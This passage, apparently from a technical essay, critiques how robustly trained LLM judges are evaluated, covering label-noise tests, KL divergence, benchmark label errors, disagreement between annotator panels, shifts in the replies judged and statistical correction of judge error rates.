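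On SummEval, the adversary accounts for about half of Qwen2.5's gain and all of LLaMA's. Training LLaMA on the vote distributions without an adversary gave a slightly worse divergence than training it on majority labels (0.62 compared with 0.59). SummEval is about half the size of the inference datasets, so overfitting is a plausible reason for the difference.

The MT-Bench results are harder to explain. Vote distributions make almost no difference there, presumably because many comparisons have a single vote, so the distribution is the same as the majority label. But the search as published also leaves those comparisons unchanged, so the adversary's gain must come either from comparisons with split votes or from an unreported way of handling zeros.

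The second possibility would change what the result means. Suppose the program skips the infinite term in the gradient for labels without votes. For a judge that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on an item with one vote, the search then moves the target from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). For a judge that predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the target ends at about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). The adversary would then act as label smoothing that gets stronger when the judge is overconfident.

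That would be a sensible way to train on single votes, but ordinary label smoothing or a temperature fitted to the votes could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the adversary with either, so its large gains on SummEval and MT-Bench don't show that searching for a worst-case target was necessary.

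## What adding noise to test labels measures

To test whether their adversary makes a judge robust, Chen and colleagues randomly changed the vote distributions in the test set and scored the judges again. The judge trained with the adversary kept the lowest KL divergence at every noise level. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the noise changes only the test labels and not the judges' predictions. Random label changes tend to affect all judges' scores about equally, so almost any judge that led without noise would still lead with it.

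### Three ways to test with noise

| Where the noise goes | What differs between noise levels | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels, with clean test labels | The model, because researchers train a new one each time | Can the method learn the right answers from bad labels? |
| Test labels, at random | The answer key | Would the comparison between models survive random errors in the key? |
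| Test labels, chosen to hurt the model | The answer key, separately for each model | How high could the model's loss be if the right labels were anywhere in the perturbation set? |

Most research on label noise adds the noise to the training labels. Researchers typically measure a method's robustness by its accuracy on clean, unseen examples, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Guo and colleagues' experiments with simulated annotators and the experiments with flipped training preferences both follow this design.

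Label noise in the training data makes a model less accurate. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier trained on 2,818 examples, 20% of them randomly mislabelled, reached 83.5% accuracy. About 1,098 clean examples would have been enough to reach the same accuracy. Adding noise to the test labels can't measure this effect, because the model has already been trained.

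### Chen and colleagues' results

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5 at noise levels from 0 to 0.25. One was trained on majority labels, one on vote distributions, and one on vote distributions with the adversary. The table shows how much each judge's KL divergence rises from no noise to the highest level. The last two columns give the adversary's lead, the difference between training on vote distributions without it and with it.

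| Dataset | Rise, majority labels | Rise, vote distributions | Rise, with the adversary | Lead, no noise | Lead, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| MNLI | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| SummEval | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 0.123 |
| MT-Bench | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.156 | 0.157 |

The adversary led on all four datasets before Chen and colleagues added any noise, and it still leads afterward. It reduces the rise with noise by at most 0.009, on SummEval, and by 0.001 or less elsewhere. The judge trained on majority labels has no protection against other plausible targets, yet with noise it loses about as much as the robust judge on SummEval and MT-Bench, and less on the inference datasets.

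Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps the model align with all plausible distributions in the perturbation set. Their test doesn't support this, because a random change is seldom close to the worst one.

### Why random noise preserves the lead

The reason follows from the definition of KL divergence. The derivation and examples here are direct calculations, not results that Chen and colleagues report. Let t be the test distribution for an item, H(t) its entropy, and ℓᵢ the model's loss on label i. The model's score is

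KL = Σ tᵢℓᵢ − H(t)

If noise changes the test distribution by d, the score changes by

Σ dᵢℓᵢ + [H(t) − H(t + d)]

The part in brackets doesn't involve the model. The sum in the first part does, but it averages to zero if the noise on each label does. Mean-zero noise therefore adds the same expected amount to every model's score, however accurate or confident the model is.

For the committee item, suppose the noise moves a tenth of the probability between entailment and neutral, in either direction with equal chance.

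| Prediction | KL from the votes, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | KL from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | KL from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Average of the two noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.233 | 0.139 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.904 | 0.594 | 1.283 | 0.938 |

Both averages are 0.035 higher than the score against the votes. The overconfident model's score varies much more from draw to draw, but the variation mostly cancels out over many items.

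Some of the swings remain visible in Chen and colleagues' results. When they raised the noise level on SNLI from 0.10 to 0.15, all three scores fell, by 0.016 for the judge trained on majority labels and 0.006 for the other two. Chance could easily cause drops of this size. On 2,000 test items, random changes of length 0.15 would typically shift the average score by about 0.009 for a model that always predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and by 0.004 for one that always predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The scores moved together, which suggests that Chen and colleagues used the same noisy labels for all three judges.

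A test set with few annotators already contains noise of this kind. If the annotators are a random sample, the difference between their votes and the population distribution averages to zero. For a population that splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), scoring against five votes instead of the population adds 0.227 to every model's expected KL divergence. Scoring against 100 votes adds about 0.01.

### Noise that favors cautious models

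Noise can't average to zero on every item. If all the annotators chose entailment, the test distribution is (1, 0, 0), and noise can only move probability from entailment to the other labels, which penalizes confident models.

| Prediction | KL from (1, 0, 0) | KL from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.223 | 0.037 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.020 | 0.084 |

The confident model scores better against the unanimous votes and worse after the noise is added, although neither model has changed. If a researcher perturbed labels this way, a method that only flattened a model's predictions would appear to make the model more robust.

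It is uncertain whether this happened in Chen and colleagues' test. They call the perturbations random but don't specify how they drew them, what the noise level measures, or how they kept the probabilities valid. The results show little sign of a strong pull toward an even split. Such a pull would have hurt the judges trained on majority labels most, because they are the most confident, but these judges lost the least on the inference datasets.

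The noise may have multiplied each label's share by a random factor and then rescaled the shares to sum to one, which would leave unanimous items unchanged. This could explain why the rises were small on MT-Bench, where many comparisons have a single vote, and larger on SummEval, where ratings from 1 to 5 leave more room for disagreement. If the noise worked this way, the test added none to the single-vote items, whose votes are the least reliable guide to the population.

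### Computing the worst case directly

A test that matched the training objective would evaluate each model on the labels in the perturbation set that are worst for that model. With cross-entropy loss and a Euclidean ball as the perturbation set, these labels add the same logit penalty as in training, which is the radius times the length of the centred logits. As long as no label probability falls below zero, a developer can compute this penalty without knowing the votes.

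On the committee item with a radius of 0.25, the worst case adds 0.42 to the cross-entropy of the model that predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 0.94 to that of the model that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Mean-zero noise adds nothing to either model's cross-entropy on average, so a worst-case test can show a difference between models that a random test does not.

The increase alone would still be a poor measure of robustness, because a model that assigns each label a probability of one third on every item has an increase of zero. The total worst-case loss is a better comparison because it also counts how well the model fits the votes. For KL divergence, the test would instead require searching the set of target distributions.

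### Random flips and accuracy

Many tests use accuracy instead of KL divergence, with one label per item. Suppose there are three labels and symmetric noise changes 20% of the test labels, half of them to each of the other two. A correct prediction matches the noisy label with probability 0.8, and a wrong prediction matches it with probability 0.1. If the model's true accuracy is a, its expected measured accuracy is

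0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a

A higher true accuracy always gives a higher expected measured accuracy, so the noise preserves the ranking. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for c labels and a noise rate of η:

noisy error = true error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

In a test with a network trained on images of handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise, the measured accuracies fell almost exactly on the predicted line. The ranking stays the same as long as the correct label remains more likely than any other single label, which with three labels means a noise rate below two thirds.

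The drop in accuracy is a misleading measure of robustness here. With 20% noise, a model with a true accuracy of 90% drops by 17 points to 73%, while one with a true accuracy of 60% drops by only 8 points to 52%. The less accurate model appears more robust because it has fewer correct predictions that noisy labels can mark as wrong.

Noise also shrinks the measured accuracy differences between models, so researchers need more test items to detect them. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 8% of items, and the reverse is true on 6%, so A's accuracy is 2 points higher. With clean labels, it takes about 1,340 items for this gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. With 20% symmetric noise, the expected gap is 1.4 points, and reaching that threshold takes about 2,470 items, or 1.84 times as many. This assumes that the models give the same wrong answer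 whenever both are wrong. If they always gave different wrong answers, the number could rise to about 2,620.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, to find the better of two binary classifiers on a fixed labelling budget, it is better to collect one label each for more items than to take the majority of several labels per item. This holds even though a majority vote reduces the noise. For example, suppose a close comparison needs 1,000 correctly labelled items. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, it would need about 2,800 labels with one per item, but about 4,800 with a majority vote of three. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding more items.

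### When noisy labels reverse a ranking

Toner and Storkey also prove that symmetric noise with the same rate for every item is the only kind that preserves the best model whatever the data and the models. Other noise can favor some mistakes over others.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction items, but annotators label 40% of the neutral items as entailment. Two models get every entailment and contradiction item right and differ only on the neutral ones.

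| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on neutral items | 80% | 70% |
| Answer when wrong | Contradiction | Entailment |
| True accuracy | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Expected accuracy on the noisy labels | 82.7% | 84.7% |

Model B scores higher because its mistakes resemble the annotators'. This could easily happen in practice, since a model trained on labels with the same bias would learn to make the same mistakes.

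For class-dependent noise, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels if, for every class, the correct label is more likely than any other. The example meets this condition, and a perfect classifier would score highest, at 86.7%. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of imperfect models, so it doesn't rule out what happens in the example.

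They also show that a model's true error is at most its shortfall from the highest possible noisy accuracy, divided by the smallest margin between the noisy-label probabilities of the correct label and any other. In the example, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This gives a limit of 20% for model A and 10% for model B, although A's true error is only 6.7%. Noisy accuracy close to the maximum is good evidence that a model is accurate, but lower noisy accuracy is weaker evidence that it is less accurate.

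### Choosing models with noisy validation labels

Developers often have to use noisy labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Guo and colleagues, for example, held out 10% of most of their datasets for this, with the annotators' noisy labels. A second theorem by Chen, Ye and colleagues shows that with 1,000 validation items, the measured accuracy exceeds the expected accuracy on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points at most 1% of the time. They call this bound very tight, but competing methods often differ by less than 4.8 points.

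Noisy validation worked well in these experiments, perhaps because the choices were easy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a network's accuracy was 74.2% at the end of training, while the version that did best on 5,000 noisy validation images reached 90.1%. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, accuracy was 69.0% when choosing with clean validation labels and 69.1% with noisy ones.

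Toner and Storkey tested more kinds of noise, using ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. They stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set hadn't improved for ten passes through the training data. In 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss function, the resulting model matched or beat one chosen with clean validation labels. This standard was lenient because they counted overlapping error ranges as a match. In one combination, models chosen with noisy labels averaged 53.9% accuracy and those chosen with clean labels averaged 75.1%, but this counted as a match because the noisy runs varied so much that the ranges overlapped.

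The results still surprised Toner and Storkey, because their theory gives no strong guarantee for most of these kinds of noise. They also found that noisy validation clearly failed when annotators confused particular pairs of classes 42% of the time. It led to the choice of a decision tree whose accuracy was 18% below the best available, but a neural network trained on the same data reached its best noisy and clean accuracy at almost the same time.

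One reason may be that a network late in training has memorized individual errors in the training labels. Those errors don't recur on the validation items, so memorizing them lowers both noisy and clean accuracy. If so, noisy accuracy would help in choosing when to stop training, but not in choosing between two finished judges with different biases.

For every method, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the test accuracy of the version with the best noisy validation accuracy, the highest test accuracy at any point in training, and the average over the last few epochs. The difference between the first two is the accuracy lost by using noisy validation labels to choose the version.

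### Errors in benchmark test sets

Real test sets contain label errors before anyone adds noise. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten common test sets, and 6% in the ImageNet validation set. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people who checked them confirmed that 54% were wrong.

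Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models. Removing the label errors did not change the ranking by top-five accuracy, which counts a model as correct if the label is among its top five guesses. But when they scored the models only on the mislabeled images, the ranking changed drastically between the original and corrected labels. A small share of label errors can therefore leave the overall ranking unchanged even if the errors make worse models score higher on the affected items.

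Label errors become much more common when benchmark designers keep only difficult items. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this with 103 image classifiers and two human relabellings of the ImageNet validation set. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group missed. A classifier can fail because an image is hard or because its label is wrong, so a set of images chosen because classifiers fail on them will include both kinds. Worst-case reweighting has the same problem in training.

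The same happens when annotators disagree. Guo tested six models on VQA v2, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each. On 19% of all questions, fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, this share rose to 66%. A benchmark made of the questions that every model failed would mostly test how well models guess one of several common answers.

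Correcting the labels can change accuracy without changing model rankings much. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet images that Guo could match and check, 32% had no correct label. For the images that do show an ImageNet class, Guo replaced the accepted answers with the classes that people had found. The best model gained credit for 26% of its previous errors but lost credit for 13% of its previous successes, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings.

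Corrections had a larger effect on effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on an unusual test set with the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test results. For 22 models trained on images and text, the average on ImageNet-Hard rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points. This change of sign is weak evidence, because some of the corrections came from language-model judges and an image-text model helped propose the candidate answers. On the half with human corrections, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4.

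Language-model judges also missed many errors. An error counted as found only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both called the label wrong. By that standard, they found 68% of the wrong labels on difficult ImageNet images. On ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult images, they found only one of the roughly 14 errors a human annotator identified. Researchers therefore can't assume a test set is clean just because such judges find few errors in it.

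Rankings are less stable on some other benchmarks. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, annotators treated "K-12" as grades 1 through 12, leaving out kindergarten.

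They corrected 100 examples from BIRD's development set and retested 16 agents. Some agents moved by as many as nine places in the ranking, and one rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. The rankings before and after correction had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.85 between the rankings on the uncorrected sample and the full development set. Testing on a larger sample with the same errors would therefore have made the rankings look more reliable than they were.

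With 100 examples, some of the changes in rank between close competitors may be due to chance. The corrections also changed some of the questions, so errors in the answer key don't explain all of the changes. Even so, the contrast with ImageNet is a good reason to relabel a sample of a benchmark before trusting its rankings. Adding random noise can't replace relabeling, because it tends to preserve any bias in the original labels.

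### What a stable lead establishes

Chen and colleagues' test shows that the adversary's lead on these test items doesn't depend on the exact vote fractions. Across the noise levels, the lead ranged from 0.025 to 0.029 on MNLI and from 0.104 to 0.123 on SummEval. If a few items with unusual votes had produced the lead, changing those votes at random could have made it vary much more.

All six noise levels score the same trained judges on the same items, so they don't provide six independent confirmations that the adversary helps. Only repeated training runs could show whether the lead would recur. This matters most on SNLI, where the lead is about 0.01, smaller than the unexplained differences of up to 0.02 between Chen and colleagues' results. On MNLI, the lead is only slightly larger than those differences. Random noise also can't show how the judges would compare if a new group of annotators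 consistently favored different labels.

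## Robustness to other annotators and other inputs

A label-noise test randomly changes labels but keeps the same annotators, question and items. A deployed judge may have to satisfy people with other standards, or grade replies unlike those it was trained on. Researchers have studied each change separately, but rarely with robustly trained judges.

### A second panel on the same summaries

In SummEval, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares both panels' ratings with those of untrained Qwen2.5 judges. The table shows correlations for the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters.

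| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge agrees moderately well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowd. A better judge might not help, since the experts' ratings predict the crowd's just as badly. Increasing the judge from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never rose above 0.05.

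The panels also differ in how well their ratings distinguish between summarization systems. Differences between systems explain 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. A developer who used the crowd's ratings to choose a system would be choosing more or less at random.

Narayanan argues that the crowd panel is not just noise, because its members' ratings correlate well with each other. This is usually measured by reliability, the expected correlation between a panel's average and that of a second, similar panel. Reliability is 0.83 for the five crowdworkers, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79 on coherence. If both panels were measuring the same thing with that much error, the judge's correlation with the crowd on coherence would be about 0.58 instead of 0.03. On this reading, the crowd consistently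 measured something different from what the experts measured.

That argument has a serious problem because copied ratings inflate any measure of agreement. Lyu and colleagues report that the five crowd ratings are identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records, which is why they used only the experts' ratings.

The copied records can account for all of the crowd's apparent reliability, according to a calculation that neither paper makes. The calculation assumes that the copied records have the same average and spread as the others, and that the ratings in the other records are unrelated. The correlation between two crowdworkers is then the share of copied records, 0.504, and the reliability of a panel of five is 5 × 0.504 / (1 + 4 × 0.504), or 0.84. Narayanan's estimates are slightly lower, at 0.48 to 0.50 for a pair and 0.82 to 0.83 for the panel.

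The calculation also makes genuine agreement on the 807 records unlikely, because people who agreed perfectly on half the summaries would presumably agree better than chance on the rest. The copies probably date from the original release, since Narayanan's figures closely match the agreement that SummEval's creators published. Anyone with the data could check by computing the reliability of the other 793 records alone.

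There is still some evidence that the crowd's ratings contain signal. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. But if the same worker rated several summaries of an article, that worker's strictness could produce the same pattern.

The near-zero correlation with the experts is still real, and Narayanan's advice to name the panel behind any agreement figure is sound. The copies strengthen the warning that high reliability doesn't make a panel's labels a good target. But SummEval is no longer convincing evidence that two groups of people hold coherent but different standards. Machine translation provides better evidence. Narayanan notes that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems substantially differently there, although the two groups also had different instructions. SummEval's experts also followed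 a different procedure from the crowd's, with a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Mixing the panels in one target

Chen and colleagues' SummEval labels come from both experts and crowdworkers. If they pooled the ratings as released, copied crowd ratings distort many of the target distributions. For example, if the experts rated a summary 5, 5 and 4, and its five crowd ratings are copies of a single 2, then five of the eight pooled ratings are 2s.

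| Rating | All eight ratings | Copies counted once | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The majority label comes from one crowdworker, and all three experts disagree with it. A ball of radius 0.25 around the pooled target contains neither the target without the copies, which is 0.47 away, nor the experts' distribution, which is 0.78 away. A radius that shrinks with the number of votes would make this worse, because the formula would count eight independent ratings when the sampling error is that of about 2.3.

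Removing the copies doesn't settle what the target should be. With eight independent ratings, the crowd would still have five eighths of the weight, only because SummEval used five crowdworkers and three experts. The mixture describes neither group, so a developer who wants a judge for both should decide on the weights or train on a separate target for each.

It is unclear how Chen and colleagues handled the copies, which matters because SummEval is one of the two datasets on which their adversary helped most. Part of that gain could come from limiting the damage from bad targets, which would be useful but different from handling honest disagreement.

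Few other datasets allow a comparison of panels. Narayanan audited 13 resources for validating judges and found only SummEval suitable for an item-by-item comparison. ChaosNLI, for example, gives the total votes for each label but not who cast them. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 keep only the three annotators, out of up to five, who agree most, so annotators appear to agree more than they did.

### When several ratings are reasonable

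A judge can also match people's votes and still misrepresent their views when the question allows only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which one person considers more than one rating reasonable. That person must pick one rating on a *forced-choice* question but can select every rating they find reasonable on a *response-set* question.

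In this invented example, people and two judges decide whether a reply is toxic.

| | Choose "toxic" when forced to pick | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Judge A | 20% | 20% |
| Judge B | 30% | 44% |

Judge A matches the forced choices exactly, so it looks better on any measure based on them. But a developer who wants to remove replies that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic should choose judge B. The two columns differ because 30% of the people who chose "not toxic" also considered "toxic" reasonable. That share is 0% for judge A and 20% for judge B. Forced choices don't record this share, so the same choices are compatible with many different sets of views.

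Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They used various measures of agreement with people to choose the best judge, then checked how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

The models resolved their uncertainty in very different ways. When they picked the negative answer for SummEval's fluency ratings, they also found the positive answer reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

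The researchers calculated response sets from existing forced choices instead of asking people for them. They did this under different assumptions, using the range they had observed in the models. The results therefore show that forced choices can be badly misleading, but not how often they are. KL divergence with the human votes as the target, the version that robust training uses, was the best of the forced-choice measures. It stayed close to the response-set measure until 20% to 30% of people who picked the negative answer also found the positive one reasonable.

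A larger perturbation set can't solve this problem. In the example, at least 80% of people consider "not toxic" reasonable and 44% consider "toxic" reasonable. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they are not a target distribution and lie outside perturbation sets of any radius. A better question can help, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling people exactly when to use an option such as "maybe" or "tie". For data that already exist, they found that asking about 100 items in both formats was enough to recover most of the advantage of response sets.

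### Newer replies and unfamiliar questions

The items also change as developers release new chatbots. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on replies from older, weaker models and tested them on replies from newer, stronger ones. Each comparison paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to a question with a known solution. The labels didn't depend on human opinion, so changes in performance can't come from changes in the annotators.

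The older models solved 17% to 26% of competition mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three language models as judges on the older models' replies, using three training methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on the newer replies, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Unfamiliarity seems to be at least part of the reason, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer replies instead did worse on the older ones. Stronger models' mistakes could also be harder to spot.

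Retraining gives a cleaner measure because it compares two judges on the same replies. Judges trained on newer replies beat those trained on older replies by 0.3 to 7.6 points when both graded newer replies. They lost little on older replies, where their scores changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer replies also helped. For one training method, it reduced the drop from 5.5 to 2.9 points for one model, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third.

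New questions caused larger drops in accuracy. Judges were less accurate on replies to questions they had never seen than on new replies to training questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest of the three models had the largest drop for each training method, so choosing a bigger judge does not guarantee a smaller drop. A test set that pairs training questions with new replies would not reveal this weakness.

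*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that decide whether a reply is harmful. When features of the replies such as their style changed, the share of harmful replies that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. On some unusual outputs, safety judges can do no better than guessing.

Errors like these can distort a comparison between chatbots. Suppose 10% of each chatbot's replies are harmful, but a judge misses 10% of the harmful replies from the first chatbot and 34% from the second. If there are no false alarms, the measured harm rates will be 9% and 6.6%, so the second chatbot will look safer because of how it writes.

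None of these studies trained judges against worst-case target distributions. Those distributions contain no new kinds of reply, so training on recent replies addresses the problem more directly.

### What statistical correction can guarantee

A developer who only needs an overall rate can leave the judge as it is and correct for its mistakes. Let θ be the share of a chatbot's replies that fail by human standards. If the judge flags a share t of the failures and a share f of the acceptable replies, the share it flags overall is

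f + (t − f)θ

People label a small sample of replies to estimate t and f. Solving for θ then corrects the judge's count on a much larger sample. If a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.05 flags 13.5% of replies, the corrected failure rate is 10%.

Two methods from 2026 refine this idea. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They set a stricter threshold for the judge's count to allow for uncertainty about t and f. This guarantees a cap on the chance of certifying a model that fails too often, even with small samples.

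*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate itself. Its method finds the values of θ, t and f that best explain both samples, but restricts t and f to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but makes the estimates steadier. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also estimated t and f separately for different levels of judge confidence.

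How much a judge adds depends heavily on how well its error rates are known. By Shen and colleagues' large-sample formulas, 100 human labels plus 10,000 verdicts from the judge above are as informative as about 220 human labels. If the developer knew t and f exactly, they would be as informative as about 5,700. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues also found a large gap between the practical and the ideal case. In their simulations with 100 human labels, using the judge beat testing on the human labels alone only when the judge caught most failures and raised few false alarms.

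Better alignment with people can make a judge more useful for supplementing human labels. On two datasets, Lyu and colleagues combined judge predictions with human labels for 10% of the items. Their steered judge improved the precision of the estimate as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human labels would have. The untrained judge gave little benefit or made the estimate worse.

Both methods depend on the judge making errors at the same rates in the small and large samples. Shen and colleagues state that the two samples must consist of independent prompts and replies from the same model. The next table shows what happens when a developer reuses t = 0.90 and f = 0.05 for a new model whose true failure rate is also 10%.

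| The judge's behavior on the new model | Share flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Catches 66% of failures instead of 90% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| Flags 7% of acceptable replies instead of 5% | 15.3% | 12.1% |

The second row uses the 24-point change that Eiras and colleagues observed. A two-point change in the false-alarm rate causes almost as much error, because acceptable replies are nine times as common as failures. More judge verdicts would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate, so a developer needs fresh human labels for each new model.

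The guarantees also rely on taking the human labels as the truth. A correction based on SummEval's experts would estimate how often experts see a failure, and one based on the crowd could give a very different estimate. Both methods handle only yes-or-no labels and correct only an average, so a developer can't use either one to learn which verdicts are wrong or how people would split on a particular reply.

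### A test that would isolate robust training

No published experiment has tested the adversary separately against sampling error, new annotators and new inputs. To do so, researchers could collect five votes per item from one pool of annotators and train several judges on those votes. They would then test each judge on familiar and new kinds of items, with votes from the original pool and from a separately recruited panel that follows the same instructions.

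| Test items | Votes from the original pool | Votes from a second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Sampling error only | Other annotators |
| New questions and newer replies | Input shift | Both changes |

Researchers would need to train at least three judges. The first two learn from the vote distributions, one without an adversary and one with it, and are otherwise the same, including the weight on the majority label. The third uses label smoothing that flattens its predictions as much as the adversary does. Researchers would try the same number of settings for the adversary and for smoothing, and choose among them using only validation votes from the original pool.

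The smoothing control matters most for the second panel. Suppose 80% of the original pool prefer reply A, but only 30% of the new panel do. Lowering the prediction from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the KL divergence between the new panel's votes and the prediction from 0.58 to 0.34, although the judge has learned nothing about the new panel. If 95% of the new panel preferred A, the same change would raise the divergence from 0.09 to 0.20. If training with the adversary beats ordinary training but not smoothing, that would show only that less confident predictions help on this panel.

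For the most direct check, researchers could collect 100 more votes from the original pool of annotators on each of a few hundred training items. If training with the adversary protects the judge against sampling error, the judge's lead should be largest on items where the original five votes differ most from the larger sample. The lead should also shrink when the researchers repeat the training with 20 votes per item.

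Ten votes per item, rather than 100, are enough to compare judges' average KL divergence over many test items, because sampling error adds the same expected amount to every judge's score. Many votes help to find the items on which a judge does worst, since with few votes the worst scores may come from unusual samples. For example, researchers could collect ten votes per panel on 2,000 test items, 90 more per panel on 300 of them, and 100 on each of 300 training items. The total would be 124,000 votes, about 40% of the number that Nie and colleagues collected for their SNLI and MNLI items.

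Repeated training matters as much as the number of votes. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, each method needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02. The researchers should also release each person's votes with an anonymous identifier, so that others can form new panels and find copied ratings.

Existing data could answer parts of the question now. Lyu and colleagues' ChaosNLI experiment lacks only a judge trained without the adversary. At 111 minutes per run, 16 runs with the adversary and 16 without would take about 59 hours. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, could supply the second panel. It doesn't matter here that all the replies come from one model, which was Narayanan's reason for rejecting the dataset. In one part of DICES, the same 123 people rated every conversation, so researchers could train on five people's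 votes and test on other groups. According to Narayanan, demographic groups there differ mainly in how readily they call a reply unsafe, a kind of consistent difference that random label noise leaves out. But that part has only 350 conversations, so the test could detect only large effects.
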